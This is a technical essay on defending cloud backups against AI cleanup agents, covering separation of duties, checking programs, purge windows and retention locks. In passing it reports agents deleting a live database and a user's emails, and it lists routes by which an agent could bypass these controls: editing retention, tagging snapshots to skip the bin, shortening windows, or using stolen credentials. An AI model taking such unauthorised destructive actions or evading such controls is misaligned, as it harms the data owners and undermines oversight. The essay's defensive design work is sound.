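*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this idea as one of eight principles for designing secure systems and calls it "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

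Accountants use the same method against fraud. David Clark and David Wilson applied it to computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). For example, a company can have different people authorise an order, record the delivery and authorise the payment, so an employee who invents an order can't also confirm that the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson's basic rule is that anyone who may create or certify a procedure may not also carry it out. An agent whose deletions pass through a checking script therefore shouldn't be able to edit that script, although a coding agent with access to the company's code often can.

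The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). According to STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, the control requires an organisation to document which duties it separates and to set access permissions that support the separation. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that the people who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit records.

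That discussion also warns that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at those systems together. For example, if a coding agent treats every ticket from AWS's FinOps Agent as an order, nobody makes a second decision about the deletion.

NIST's control mainly addresses people who abuse their access, but a cleanup agent is more likely to make a mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key version also covers accidents, but only if a single accident can't affect both keys.

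### Five roles

For deleting backups, the work divides into five roles:

1. The cleanup agent proposes. It reads the inventory and any tickets or migration plans, then names the exact snapshots it wants to delete.
2. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks each proposal against fixed rules.
3. The recovery owner approves the proposals that need a person's judgement, including changes to retention.
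4. The storage service, or a small program that does nothing else, carries out the deletion under its own identity.
5. An identity that nobody uses day to day controls the purge. The deleted snapshot first waits in a purge window, and only this identity can shorten that wait.

The person responsible for recovery should approve deletions, rather than the person responsible for storage costs, because whoever reports the savings has an incentive to approve.

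The table shows how a company could set this up on AWS. Most of the names come from *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2*, AWS's list of permissions for its server and snapshot service.

| Role | May read | May mark | May delete | May configure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup agent | Snapshots and their locks: `ec2:DescribeSnapshots`, `ec2:DescribeLockedSnapshots` | A "proposed" tag only: `ec2:CreateTags` | Nothing | Nothing |
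| Checking program | The same, plus machine images, legal holds and restore-test records in every account | A "checked" tag only: `ec2:CreateTags` | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recovery owner | Everything the checking program can read | An "approved" tag only: `ec2:CreateTags` | Nothing | Nothing directly; approves changes |
| Execution identity | The proposals, checks and approvals | Nothing | Snapshots with the required tags: `ec2:DeleteSnapshot` | Approved changes only: `ec2:ModifySnapshotTier`, `dlm:UpdateLifecyclePolicy`, `backup:UpdateBackupPlan` |
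| Purge identity | Snapshots in the Recycle Bin | Nothing | Nothing directly; the Recycle Bin erases snapshots when the window ends | The purge window and governance locks: `rbin:UpdateRule`, `rbin:DeleteRule`, `ec2:UnlockSnapshot` |

The backup schedule needs a separate identity that can create, copy and lock snapshots. It has no part in deleting them.

Limits on tagging matter as much as limits on deleting, because an agent with unrestricted `ec2:CreateTags` can tag any snapshot "approved" and the execution identity will then delete it. IAM policies can limit a tagging permission to particular tags, so the company should set that limit for every role that marks snapshots.

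AWS's permission categories are too broad to separate taking backups from deleting them. Creating a snapshot and deleting one are both in the "Write" category, so an administrator who gives an agent every write permission to let it take backups also lets it delete them.

By default, AWS users can't work with snapshot locks, according to AWS's *Control access to Amazon EBS snapshot lock*, or move snapshots to the archive, according to AWS's *Required IAM permissions for archiving Amazon EBS snapshots*. An agent gets these permissions only if someone grants them or if it runs with the credentials of an engineer who has them.

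Separating these roles can fail if the agent can read another role's credentials. An agent running on a laptop that stores the recovery owner's password, for example, can also act as the recovery owner. The company has to keep the execution identity's credentials somewhere the agent can't read, which PocketOS had not done with its token.

### What the reference designs tested

Two proposed designs from 2026 divide the work of infrastructure agents in a similar way. Their worked examples cover servers and running programs rather than backups.

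*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an architecture for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design assumes that an attacker has already taken control of the agent, so every safeguard has to work outside the language model. Agents may read freely and propose changes by editing a shared file. A person reviews each edit before other software applies it. Agents need a person's approval to make direct changes in production. They need approval for deletions even in test environments, and they can't make them in production at all.

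Podala Narasimha's design enforces some limits twice, once at a gateway that handles all the agent's requests and again in Kubernetes. The gateway has more information about what the agent is trying to do, while Kubernetes can refuse a request even if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. For backups, the checking program corresponds to the gateway, and the retention floor corresponds to the limits in Kubernetes.

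Reviewing changes in a shared file also lets a person roll back a bad edit. This helps less with backups than with running programs, because restoring an old retention rule doesn't bring back purged snapshots.

The paper reports no measurements. It analyzes four attacks theoretically and proposes experiments for later. It also acknowledges that a policy can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

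*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) reports tests of a design in which the agent proposes an action but has no credentials for the system the action would change. If the proposal passes the checks, a separate component issues a signed permission for one exact action on one exact target. A gateway checks that the agent's request matches the permission, uses up the permission and carries out the action. An agent with permission to delete one old test snapshot therefore can't delete a different one by substituting its identifier.

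All 58 tests passed, including one that covers 12 attack scenarios. In one experiment, 82 of 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions succeeded, one for each permission. In another, 32 identical requests arrived at once, and the target changed only once.

The tests ran on a single workstation with a simulated target. A script stood in for the compromised agent, so the results don't show how often a real language model would try the same actions. He and Yu also tested a deliberately lax policy, which authorised a harmful action, and the gateway carried it out. Their design can ensure that only authorised actions happen, but it can't correct a bad authorisation.

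Evidence from working systems is thin. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that help run networks and computer systems. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations. It recommends tying each level of autonomy to a set of permitted tools, independent checks, spending limits and a way to reverse changes. It also warns against treating a safeguard as proven for language-model agents just because it works elsewhere in computing. That caution applies to the five roles, because separation of duties is well established but none of these papers tested it on an agent that prunes backups.

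### Editing retention is a bulk deletion

An agent without `ec2:DeleteSnapshot` can still destroy backups if it can change how long a service keeps them. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the general problem with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, and whether O'Hara can change who may edit that list.

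The question for a cleanup agent is whether it could cause the loss of a recovery point by any means. Each of the AWS permissions below can lead to the loss of a backup, even though none is a permission to delete one.

| Permission | How it can cost the company a backup |
|---|---|
| `dlm:UpdateLifecyclePolicy` | Shortens the retention period for scheduled snapshots or lowers the number kept |
| `backup:UpdateBackupPlan` | Shortens the retention period for future backups |
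| `backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle` | Brings forward the expiry of an existing backup |
| `rds:ModifyDBInstance` | Sets a database's automated backups to zero days, which deletes them all |
| `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` | Makes every stored object past a chosen age expire |
| `ec2:DeleteTags` | Removes the tag that keeps a disk in its backup schedule |
| `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` | Destroys the encryption key that a backup needs |

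Searching a policy for permission to delete snapshots would find none of these. The database permission is especially awkward because it also covers ordinary changes, such as moving a database to a smaller server. A company that lets an agent resize databases to save money has also let it turn off those databases' automated backups.

A daily limit on the agent's deletions can't stop such an edit partway either, because the agent issues only one command and the storage service does the deleting.

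The company should therefore treat a retention change as a proposal to delete every copy that the change would remove. Suppose the agent wants to cut the example database's retention from 35 days to 7, on a service that applies the change to existing copies. The checking program would list 28 deletions. Seven of those copies are 7 to 13 days old, under the 14-day minimum, so the program would refuse the change.

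A cut to 14 days would remove only the 21 copies above the floor. If the company allows three deletions a day, the agent could still reach 14 days by shortening the retention period by three days each day for a week. Someone would then have a week to object, and the first steps would delete only the oldest copies.

Some services apply a new retention period only to future backups, so the list of existing copies to delete would be empty. The program also needs to work out which copies will remain once the change has taken full effect. After a cut to 7 days, there would be seven daily copies, all less than a week old, which is well short of the floor.

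### The checking program

The program works through the following steps. N is the smallest number of recovery points that the company wants to keep for any disk.

1. **Build a complete inventory.** List the snapshots, machine images, legal holds and restore tests in every account and region the company uses. If any listing fails, refuse the whole batch. A proposal also fails if its snapshot isn't in the inventory.
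2. **Look for a legal hold.** Refuse if the snapshot is on hold.
3. **Compare its age with the floor.** Refuse if the snapshot is too recent.
4. **Count what would be left.** Refuse unless at least N recovery points of the same disk would remain, with at least one outside the account.
5. **Protect the newest tested copy.** A restore test is a trial recovery that shows a recovery point can be used. Refuse if this snapshot is the newest one to have passed.
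6. **Look for anything that depends on the snapshot.** This includes machine images, restores in progress, backup tools that still manage it and open tickets that mention it.
7. **Apply the daily cap.** Refuse if the program has already passed the day's maximum number of deletions.
8. **Otherwise refuse.** The proposal passes only if the program has a clear answer to every question above.

The last step follows another principle in Saltzer and Schroeder, that access should require a reason to grant it rather than a reason to refuse it. If a bug makes this program refuse too much, the agent stops saving money and someone notices. A bug in a program that approves every deletion unless it finds a problem can let bad deletions through for months without anyone noticing.

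An incomplete inventory is dangerous because a snapshot on legal hold looks like any other if the list of holds failed to load. AWS Backup enforces only the holds that someone has entered there, so the company needs its own register of holds for the program to read.

While the example database is running normally, daily snapshots and a 14-day floor always leave at least 14 copies, so setting N to 7 has no effect. If the snapshots stop, then two weeks after the last one the floor no longer protects any of them, but the program still keeps the newest seven.

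The same rule would have saved the old invoices in the earlier timeline, because the snapshot holding them was the only copy of its disk. But it also stops the program from deleting the last few snapshots of any retired disk, including the many that nobody needs, so the recovery owner has to decide about those.

The program must check proposals one at a time and remove each accepted snapshot from its working inventory before it checks the next. Otherwise, it could approve ten deletions that are each safe alone but together leave too few copies. He and Yu describe the same problem with servers. A service needs two of its three servers, and two agents each get approval to take a different one offline, which leaves only one running. Their tested design doesn't solve this. A company with several cleanup agents should send all their proposals through one checking program.

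Each proposal should name a snapshot by its identifier, so that if a connection fails and the agent repeats the request, it deletes nothing more. Repeating a request to delete "the oldest snapshot" would delete a second one.

The execution identity should also rerun the checks immediately before each deletion. At DataTalks.Club, the list of resources changed between the plan and the command. Rerunning the checks reduces the risk of such a change but can't eliminate it, because AWS's delete command can't include a condition such as "only if seven others remain". If something changes after the last check, the purge window leaves time to recover the snapshot.

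None of these steps needs a language model. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* that cloud agents need guardrails and a mixture of language-model steps and conventional programming. They point out that people can validate the results of cloud work more easily than they can test new code. Their experiments used prototypes based on older models, so the success rates are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The recovery owner, or an engineer they trust, can also read a short program in full.

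### Ten proposals for the example database

Suppose the example database has its usual 35 daily snapshots, from today's to one that is 34 days old. The company has set a 14-day floor, an N of 7 and a cap of three deletions a day. It also keeps one full copy of the 20-day-old snapshot in a second account. The agent proposes ten deletions in this order:

| | Proposed deletion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
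| 1 | 34 days old | Pass | |
| 2 | 33 days old | Pass | |
| 3 | 32 days old | Refuse | On legal hold |
| 4 | 30 days old | Refuse | A machine image depends on it |
| 5 | 29 days old | Pass | |
| 6 | 28 days old | Refuse | The day's three deletions have already passed |
| 7 | 16 days old | Refuse | It is the newest copy to have passed a restore test |
| 8 | 9 days old | Refuse | It is below the 14-day floor |
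| 9 | Copy in the second account | Refuse | It is the only copy outside the main account |
| 10 | An identifier the program can't find | Refuse | It is not in the inventory |

The refusals call for different responses. The agent can propose the 28-day-old snapshot again tomorrow, and the 16-day-old one once a newer copy passes a restore test. The unknown identifier may belong to a snapshot deleted after the agent made its list, or the model may have made it up, so someone should find out which. If unknown identifiers appear often, the agent is working from bad data.

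Deleting the three snapshots that passed saves only $4 a month, all of it from the two oldest, which free 40 GB each. Deleting the 29-day-old snapshot frees nothing, because the neighbouring snapshots still use all its blocks. The company would lose a restore date and save no money, so it would be sensible to add a step that refuses deletions with no real saving.

Carrying out all ten proposals would have saved the company about $106 a month. Of that, $100 would have come from deleting the copy in the second account, the only copy that would survive if an intruder took over the main account. Keeping it costs $1,200 a year. If losing everything in the main account would cost $200,000, the copy is worth keeping as long as the yearly chance of such a loss is above 0.6%.

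A cap of three deletions a day is too low for a large backlog. Javed's team found 9,408 leftover snapshots from two disks. If the snapshots had met all the other conditions, the program would have kept 14 and allowed 9,394 deletions, which would take more than eight years at three a day or 94 days at 100 a day. The recovery owner can raise the cap for one cleanup, but the agent must not be able to change it.

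The program can't check whether the rules were right for this data. If nobody recorded that the auditors want the 33-day-old copy, that copy passes every check for deletion.

### Does a second AI agent count as a second party?

A company could ask a second language-model agent to review the first agent's proposals. It would be quicker than a person and could read far more background. It can also have its own identity and permissions, which meets the formal requirement that no single identity can finish the task alone, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle allows programs to hold the keys.

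The harder requirement is that one accident shouldn't affect both agents. If they run on the same model, they are likely to misread the same ambiguous description or share the same outdated idea of how a retention setting works. This can happen without any contact between them, whereas two people have to agree before they can cheat together.

The two agents may also share the same data. If the inventory doesn't record that a snapshot holds the only copy of some invoices, a second agent using the same inventory won't discover this through more reasoning. The agents can also make the same mistake because one person wrote the instructions for both. If someone on the finance team tells them that snapshots older than 90 days are waste, both will start from that assumption.

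A reviewer prevents fewer losses if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first agent. In an invented example, the first agent wrongly proposes deleting 20 needed copies in a year, and the reviewer misses 10% of such mistakes. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the company loses about two copies. But if 12 of the 20 mistakes happened because nobody had recorded why the copies mattered, the reviewer misses all 12 and about one of the other eight, so the company loses about 13. Neither He and Yu nor Podala Narasimha measured how often two models make the same mistake.

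Several changes would make a second agent more independent:

- It runs on a model from a different developer. This helps only partly, because developers train their models on much of the same public documentation.
- It has access to records that the first agent doesn't use, such as past restore requests, migration plans and the register of legal holds.
- The recovery owner writes its instructions and asks it to look for reasons to keep each copy.
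- It reaches its own conclusion before it reads the first agent's reasons.
- It has separate credentials, and the first agent can't edit its instructions or its records.

A reviewer is probably most useful when it can see different records from the proposer, because the missing fact is often what a copy is for. A company could test the reviewer by adding a few copies it knows it needs to a trial batch of proposed deletions and counting how many the reviewer catches.

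Even a well-designed reviewer is safer if it can refuse deletions but not approve them. Its mistakes may then waste some storage, but they never cause a deletion on their own. Similarly, in He and Yu's design, a model's judgement can count as evidence, alongside human review and automatic tests, but evidence alone doesn't authorise an action. So a second agent is a useful extra check, but it shouldn't replace the recovery owner where the company requires a person's decision. The recovery owner may also see "reviewed by AI" on a proposal and stop looking closely.

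Podala Narasimha uses two agents to guard against instructions an attacker might plant in logs or tickets. One agent reads the logs and tickets but can't change anything. The other plans the actions but never sees the raw text. This works even if both agents run on the same model, because it depends on what each one can access. A company whose cleanup agent reads snapshot descriptions or tickets from outsiders could do the same.

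### What a one-person team can do

In a small company, one person may pay the bill, run the servers and be responsible for the backups, with no colleague to approve deletions. That person can still separate most of the roles, because a program can check each deletion and a separate account can carry it out. The agent should have its own restricted login, and the person should keep the administrator's credentials off the machine where the agent runs.

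When no second person is available to approve a deletion, a delay with a notice can serve instead. The agent proposes the deletion, the checking program passes it, and the execution identity waits, perhaps for a week, before acting. Meanwhile the owner receives a message listing the exact snapshots and can cancel. The purge window adds another wait after the deletion.

The notice has to reach the owner through a channel the agent can't access. Summer Yue's agent deleted hundreds of her emails, and a cleanup agent with access to the owner's inbox could delete the warning about its own work. A text message or a separate email account is safer.

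The owner also has to decide whether a deletion can go ahead when nobody replies. It can for an ordinary old snapshot if plenty of others remain. A retention change or the deletion of a disk's last copy should wait for a reply, because the owner may be ill or on holiday, and keeping a snapshot for another month costs little.

A delay gives owners a good chance to catch slips. If Grigorev had received a list of what would be deleted a day before the "destroy" command ran, he would probably have noticed his live database on it. A delay helps much less when the owner has forgotten something. In the invoice timeline, an engineer who forgot in May that the old server held the only copy would probably still not have remembered a week later.

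Notes can help preserve what an engineer knows about a disk. If the engineer had tagged the disk "only copy of old invoices" when detaching it in March, and Compute Optimizer or a script had copied the tag to the snapshot, the checking program could have refused the deletion in May. The engineer who wrote the tag in March would have been the second party. A compliance-mode lock works in a similar way, because it still holds when the owner later comes under pressure to cut the bill.

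A sole owner might also ask someone outside the company, such as a bookkeeper or a trusted contractor, to hold the credentials for the purge identity. That person needs to ask why the owner wants the credentials and be suspicious if the request comes from the agent, but doesn't need to understand storage.

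## How does a purge window work, and how long should it be?

A purge window gives a company time to restore a deleted snapshot if somebody turns out to need it, as with the 33-day-old snapshot that the auditors wanted.

### From live to purged

A recovery point can pass through four states.

| State | What people can still do | What moves it to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Restore data from it | A delete command or a lifecycle rule |
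| Marked for deletion | See it in the usual lists and cancel the deletion | A timer, or a second identity that carries out the deletion |
| Hidden but recoverable | Find it in a separate list and bring it back | A timer |
| Purged | Nothing | |

Most services use only one of the two middle states. Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS, leaves a marked disk in its usual lists. AWS moves a deleted snapshot to its Recycle Bin, where people can view it and change its tags but must restore it before using it for anything else, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*. Google Cloud's storage service leaves deleted files out of its lists unless someone asks for them. A company on AWS that also waits a week before carrying out an approved deletion gets all four states.

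Any identity with permission to delete can start the purge window. On AWS, nobody can erase an item before the window ends, because the Recycle Bin has no command for deleting items by hand. Restoring a snapshot destroys nothing, so the company can let more people restore than delete. When AWS launched the Recycle Bin, it suggested creating a separate administrator for it. In the five-role design, the purge identity does that job.

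AWS gives little notice of individual deletions. AWS's *Monitor Recycle Bin using Amazon EventBridge* lists events about the bin's rules, such as an attempt to change a locked one, but no event for a snapshot entering the bin. The bin has also covered disks since late 2025, according to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), but AWS sends a disk's deletion event only after the purge. An alarm on that event would go off too late for a team to undo the deletion. The execution identity should therefore send its own notice when it deletes a backup, with the purge date and instructions for undoing the deletion.

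A restored snapshot also needs an owner. AWS Backup stops managing a snapshot it created once that snapshot is restored from the Recycle Bin, so the snapshot stays until someone deletes it. The next cleanup could easily list it as an orphan, so whoever restores a snapshot should tag it with the reason.

### Defaults, limits and charges

| Service | Default window | Possible range | Cost of holding the data | Does scheduled expiry pass through the window? |
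|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Recycle Bin, for EBS snapshots | None until the customer creates a rule | 1 to 365 days | The normal snapshot rate | Yes, unless the customer excludes the snapshot by tag |
| Azure Backup soft delete | 14 days | 14 to 180 days | 14 days free, then normal backup charges | Yes after a retention cut; less clear for ordinary expiry |
| Google Cloud Storage soft delete | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or 0 to turn it off | The normal storage rate | Yes |
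| AWS encryption keys | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | No charge per GB | Keys have no scheduled expiry; someone must request each deletion |

The AWS bin has the longest range, but each rule works only in its own region, according to AWS's *Create a Recycle Bin retention rule*. If a company had a rule in its main region but not in the region that holds its remote copies, it would lose those copies immediately if an agent deleted them as duplicates. The first rule for each type of resource may also take a while to start working, so someone should delete and restore a test snapshot before a cleanup begins.

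The bin accepts only EBS disks, EBS snapshots and the machine images built on them. It doesn't accept RDS automated backups, so it offers no protection when an agent sets a database's retention period to zero. If the bin purges a machine image's snapshots before the image itself, nobody can recover the image, so AWS advises giving the snapshots a window at least as long as the image's.

Azure's window covers recovery points deleted in bulk by a retention cut, such as the 28 lost from the example database. According to Microsoft, soft delete keeps these points for the length of the window, and the owner can recover them by raising the retention period again. This protection does not cover log backups of the database systems SQL Server and SAP HANA.

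Microsoft's description covers points lost through policy changes, but not those that expire normally. According to a reply on Microsoft's question forum, expired points also stay soft-deleted if the feature is on. A forum reply is weak evidence, so a company should check its own vault before counting on those extra days.

Azure's free allowance covers the last 14 days of the window, so a customer with a 60-day window pays normal rates for the first 46 days.

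Google Cloud's soft delete feature protects files in Cloud Storage, where companies often keep database exports. Files that a lifecycle rule deletes enter the purge window, and according to Google Cloud, no lifecycle rule can purge them until it ends. But if someone deletes the whole project that contains the storage, soft delete can't bring the files back.

The waiting period for encryption keys works differently, because AWS blocks all use of a key as soon as someone schedules its deletion. If the key is in daily use, something should soon fail and alert the owner, who can cancel the deletion. AWS warns that resources already unlocked may keep working until they next need the key. An old archive might not need its key until someone tries to restore it, which could be years later. A customer can set an alarm for any attempt to use a key during the waiting period, but it won't go off if nobody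 tries.

### What Railway changed after PocketOS

When the agent deleted PocketOS's live database, Railway already had a purge window for deletions made from the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems. But the agent sent its request through the API, the interface for software, which had no purge window.

Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help with a disk deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

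| Deletion | Before | Since the week of 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A disk, from the dashboard | Reversible for 48 hours | Reversible for 48 hours |
| A disk, through the API | Immediate | Reversible for 48 hours |
| The backups of a disk deleted through the API | Disappeared from the customer's view with the disk | Railway delays their deletion too |

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the date, and Abdelwahab describes the change to backups. The old arrangement protected people, who mostly click, but not scripts and agents, which mostly use the API. A company choosing a provider should therefore ask whether the purge window covers every way of deleting data.

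Nobody can shorten the new window. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot told a user that even staff couldn't. Until the window ends, a deleted disk can still count towards a resource limit, which stopped the user in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* from redeploying a service. AWS also counts disks in the bin towards a customer's quotas, so a team that deletes a disk to make room may have to wait.

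### How long is long enough?

Forty-eight hours suits a live database, because its users complain within minutes. A missing backup may take much longer to notice. Suppose that the time until somebody notices a wrong deletion follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 days. This means that the chance of discovery is the same every day, about 9.5%, for as long as nobody has noticed. The share of mistakes that a window of *w* days catches is then:

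share caught = 1 − e^(−*w*/10)

A 7-day window catches 50%, a 14-day window 75% and a 30-day window 95%. Railway's two days would catch 18%.

The assumed 10-day average is probably far too optimistic for backups. The eight past faults used earlier to set the retention floor took an average of 4.6 days to discover, but they were in live data that staff worked with every day. Without checks, people discover that a snapshot is missing only when they need it, and in the earlier examples, the chance of needing an old copy is 2% a year. The table compares these two assumptions with a third, in which the company runs a monthly restore test on every copy it has promised to keep.

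| Window | Noticed after 10 days on average | Noticed only when needed | Monthly restore test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18% | 0.01% | 7% |
| 7 days | 50% | 0.04% | 23% |
| 14 days | 75% | 0.08% | 47% |
| 30 days | 95% | 0.17% | 100% |
| 365 days | 100% | 2% | 100% |

In the middle column, even the longest window that AWS allows catches only one mistake in 50. Without checks, a window does little more than extend the retention period. The copies still have some value during that time, but hardly anyone will discover a mistake.

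People probably notice some wrong deletions soon and others only when they need the copy. If the two groups are equal in size and people notice the first after 10 days on average, they will notice about 48% of all wrong deletions within a 30-day window and 51% within a 365-day window. Almost all of the benefit comes in the first month, and recovering more backups depends on finding the second group of mistakes sooner.

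### Restore tests that look for missing copies

A restore test can find missing copies only if it starts from a list of what should exist. A test that picks a snapshot from the current inventory will never pick one that the agent has deleted. The usual test, restoring the newest backup, is also likely to miss deletions, because that is the backup a cleanup agent is least likely to remove.

The recovery owner should write the list, and the agent should not have permission to edit it. For the example database, the list might include yesterday's copy, one from two weeks ago, one from a month ago and the copy in the second account. A program restores each one to a temporary disk and checks that the database opens and contains records up to the expected date. If the month-old copy is missing, the program sends the recovery owner the names and purge dates of the snapshots in the bin that could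 replace it.

The window should be at least as long as the interval between tests. With monthly tests and a 14-day window, the bin purges more than half of the wrongly deleted copies before the next test. With weekly tests, the company would find every missing copy on the list within seven days and have at least seven more to restore it. Testing a quarter of the list each week would catch only about half of the missing copies in time, because only half of the list is tested in any 14 days.

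The program can also check daily that every copy on the list still exists, without restoring any of them. This finds deletions within a day but misses copies that exist but no longer work, for example because an agent has scheduled the deletion of their encryption key. A real restore would fail at once and, if the company had set AWS's alarm, trigger it during the waiting period. The interval between full restores should therefore be shorter than the waiting period for keys.

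No test helps with copies that nobody listed. In the invoice timeline, the company had forgotten that the old server's disk mattered, so it wouldn't have listed the disk. The other means of detection is to publish a list of deletions, which might reach someone who remembers why the disk mattered.

A 180-day window could still have saved the invoices, because the auditor asked for an invoice 168 days after the snapshot was deleted. The engineer would also have needed to know to look in the bin, because Compute Optimizer's rollback can't use a snapshot until someone restores it from there.

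### What one window costs

Suppose the company has no retention floor and deletes the 28 oldest snapshots of the example database, which frees 1,120 GB. Holding that data for 14 more days costs:

1,120 GB × $0.05 × 14/30 = about $26

The company pays this once and then saves $56 a month. *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) uses the same formula for Google Cloud, multiplying the length of the window by the amount deleted and the storage price. In its example, a customer deletes 100,000 GB in a month, and a 7-day window adds about $460, or 2.3%, to the bill for storing 1,000,000 GB.

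If ordinary expiries also go through the window, as they do on AWS by default once a rule covers them, the example database's cost recurs every month. With 7-day retention and a 14-day window, the company effectively keeps each snapshot for 21 days. One snapshot enters the bin and another leaves it every day, so the bin always holds 14. They cost 14 × 40 GB × $0.05 = $28 a month, which halves the $56 saving.

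A customer can avoid this by tagging scheduled snapshots so that they skip the bin. AWS's *Announcing customized delete protection for Amazon EBS Snapshots and EBS-backed AMIs* (2024) describes these exclusion tags as a way to reduce storage costs. The tags make sense for temporary snapshots that nobody would restore, but on ordinary backups they create a way around the purge window, because a tagged snapshot skips the bin no matter who deletes it.

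The law can also limit the length of the purge window. If a customer asks the company to erase a record, 35-day retention followed by a 14-day window leaves the record in a recoverable copy for up to 49 days. The company has to include the window in the schedule it gives the customer.

### An agent that can change the window

An agent that can edit the bin's rules can shorten or remove the purge window before it deletes anything. It could cut the window from 14 days to 1, perhaps to save money, and then delete 28 snapshots, which the bin would purge the next day. If it removed the rule before deleting them, AWS would purge them immediately. Shortening the window after a deletion does not affect data already in the bin, because AWS and Google Cloud both fix the length at the moment of deletion.

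AWS addresses this by letting customers lock the rule. According to AWS's *Lock a Recycle Bin retention rule*, even users with the necessary permissions can't change or delete a locked rule until someone unlocks it and a delay of 7 to 30 days passes. Nobody can bypass the delay. AWS recommends basing its length on how long the company took to discover and deal with past security breaches. That advice concerns intruders, but the method also suits mistakes by agents.

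During the delay, AWS sends a notice every day, and anyone with permission can lock the rule again. AWS's *Recycle Bin Service events* describes delivery of these notices as "best effort", so some may not arrive, and a program should also compare the rule each day with its intended settings. If the rule has changed, AWS's activity log records who changed it.

AWS can't lock a rule that has exclusion tags or one that covers only snapshots with certain tags. A company that wants a lock must therefore send every deleted snapshot in the region through the bin, including those that expire on schedule. For the example database, the lock costs the $28 a month that exclusion tags would have saved. That is probably worth paying, since an agent that can add tags could otherwise tag any snapshot to skip the window.

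The company can still keep some copies longer, because AWS applies the longer window when two rules cover the same snapshot. A locked 14-day rule can cover everything, while a second rule gives 180 days to snapshots that the checking program has tagged as the last copy of a disk. The second rule can't be locked, but if an agent removes that rule or the tag, the snapshot still gets 14 days.

On Azure, the protection that soft delete gives depends on the region. Microsoft fully enforces soft delete for its main type of backup vault in five regions. In the others, enforcement is in preview, and someone can still turn soft delete off with an older version of Microsoft's tools and then delete backups immediately. Virtual-machine snapshots kept for quick restores have even less protection, because people can delete them before the window ends. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Backup* describes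 an optional "always-on" setting that nobody can reverse, and recommends an alert for any attempt to disable soft delete.

Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* lists the permission to update storage buckets among those needed to turn off the purge window, so a cleanup agent shouldn't have that permission. An organisation can also set a policy that requires a minimum window. For encryption keys, AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* describes a condition that limits which waiting periods an identity may choose. A company could use it to prevent anyone from requesting 7 days instead of 30.

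### Held data looks like waste

Data in a purge window costs money and nobody uses it, so a cost tool is likely to flag it. Google Cloud's *Soft delete recommender* suggests turning soft delete off for storage that costs at least $20 if the held data accounts for more than half of the customer's monthly Cloud Storage costs. The recommendation includes a warning about data loss and an estimate of the monthly saving.

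A large mistaken deletion can trigger this advice. Suppose a customer keeps 10,000 GB of backups with a 90-day window, at $0.02 per GB-month, and an agent wrongly deletes 6,000 GB. Over the next month the deleted data costs $120 of a $200 bill, which meets both conditions. If an agent then followed the recommendation, the 6,000 GB would stay recoverable until its 90 days ended, because Google Cloud keeps the window that applied when the files were deleted, but the remaining 4,000 GB would lose its protection against later deletions.

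People also turn purge windows off to save money. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, disabled soft delete on the Google Cloud storage where it keeps customers' backups. It already kept backups for 7 days, and soft delete would have added another 7 days of storage at the customers' expense. This is a reasonable choice if the danger is damage to the live database, but the backups can't be recovered if someone deletes them.

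Every cost report should show held data on its own labeled line, with its purge dates, and leave it out of the list of possible savings. AWS automatically tags everything in the Recycle Bin, and according to AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin*, customers can use the tag to separate these costs in their bills. The company should count a saving only after the purge, so that the agent gains nothing by reporting it early.

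An agent also needs to know that an item held in the purge window counts as deleted. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw that a disk still appeared in the list, reported that Railway's delete commands had no effect, and kept rerunning them, although Railway had emailed a link for undoing the deletion. An agent that made the same mistake might look for another way to remove the disk, so its instructions should explain the window and how to read an item's status.

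### Notices that nobody reads

meirelon's case also shows that sending a notice isn't enough, since the emailed link didn't prevent the confusion. A daily message about routine deletions soon becomes something people archive unread. Grouping the snapshots by disk makes it much shorter. The thousands of snapshots in Javed's cleanup would fit on two lines, one for each disk, with the number of copies deleted and the number left. Disks with no copies left should come first.

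If the company knows who used the data, the notice should go to them, because the recovery owner may not recognise an old accounting server. In case nobody reads the notices, a daily check should confirm that the copies the company promised to keep still exist. If one is missing, the check should open a ticket that stays open until someone deals with it. The company should test this occasionally by deleting a worthless copy that is included in the check.

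### Faults older than the window

A purge window starts when someone deletes a copy, which may be long after the data was corrupted. Suppose a faulty update starts corrupting the example database and staff discover it 60 days later. With 35-day retention and a 14-day window that also holds expired snapshots, the oldest recoverable copy is about 49 days old and already contains the corruption, even though every deletion followed the rules and the window worked as designed.

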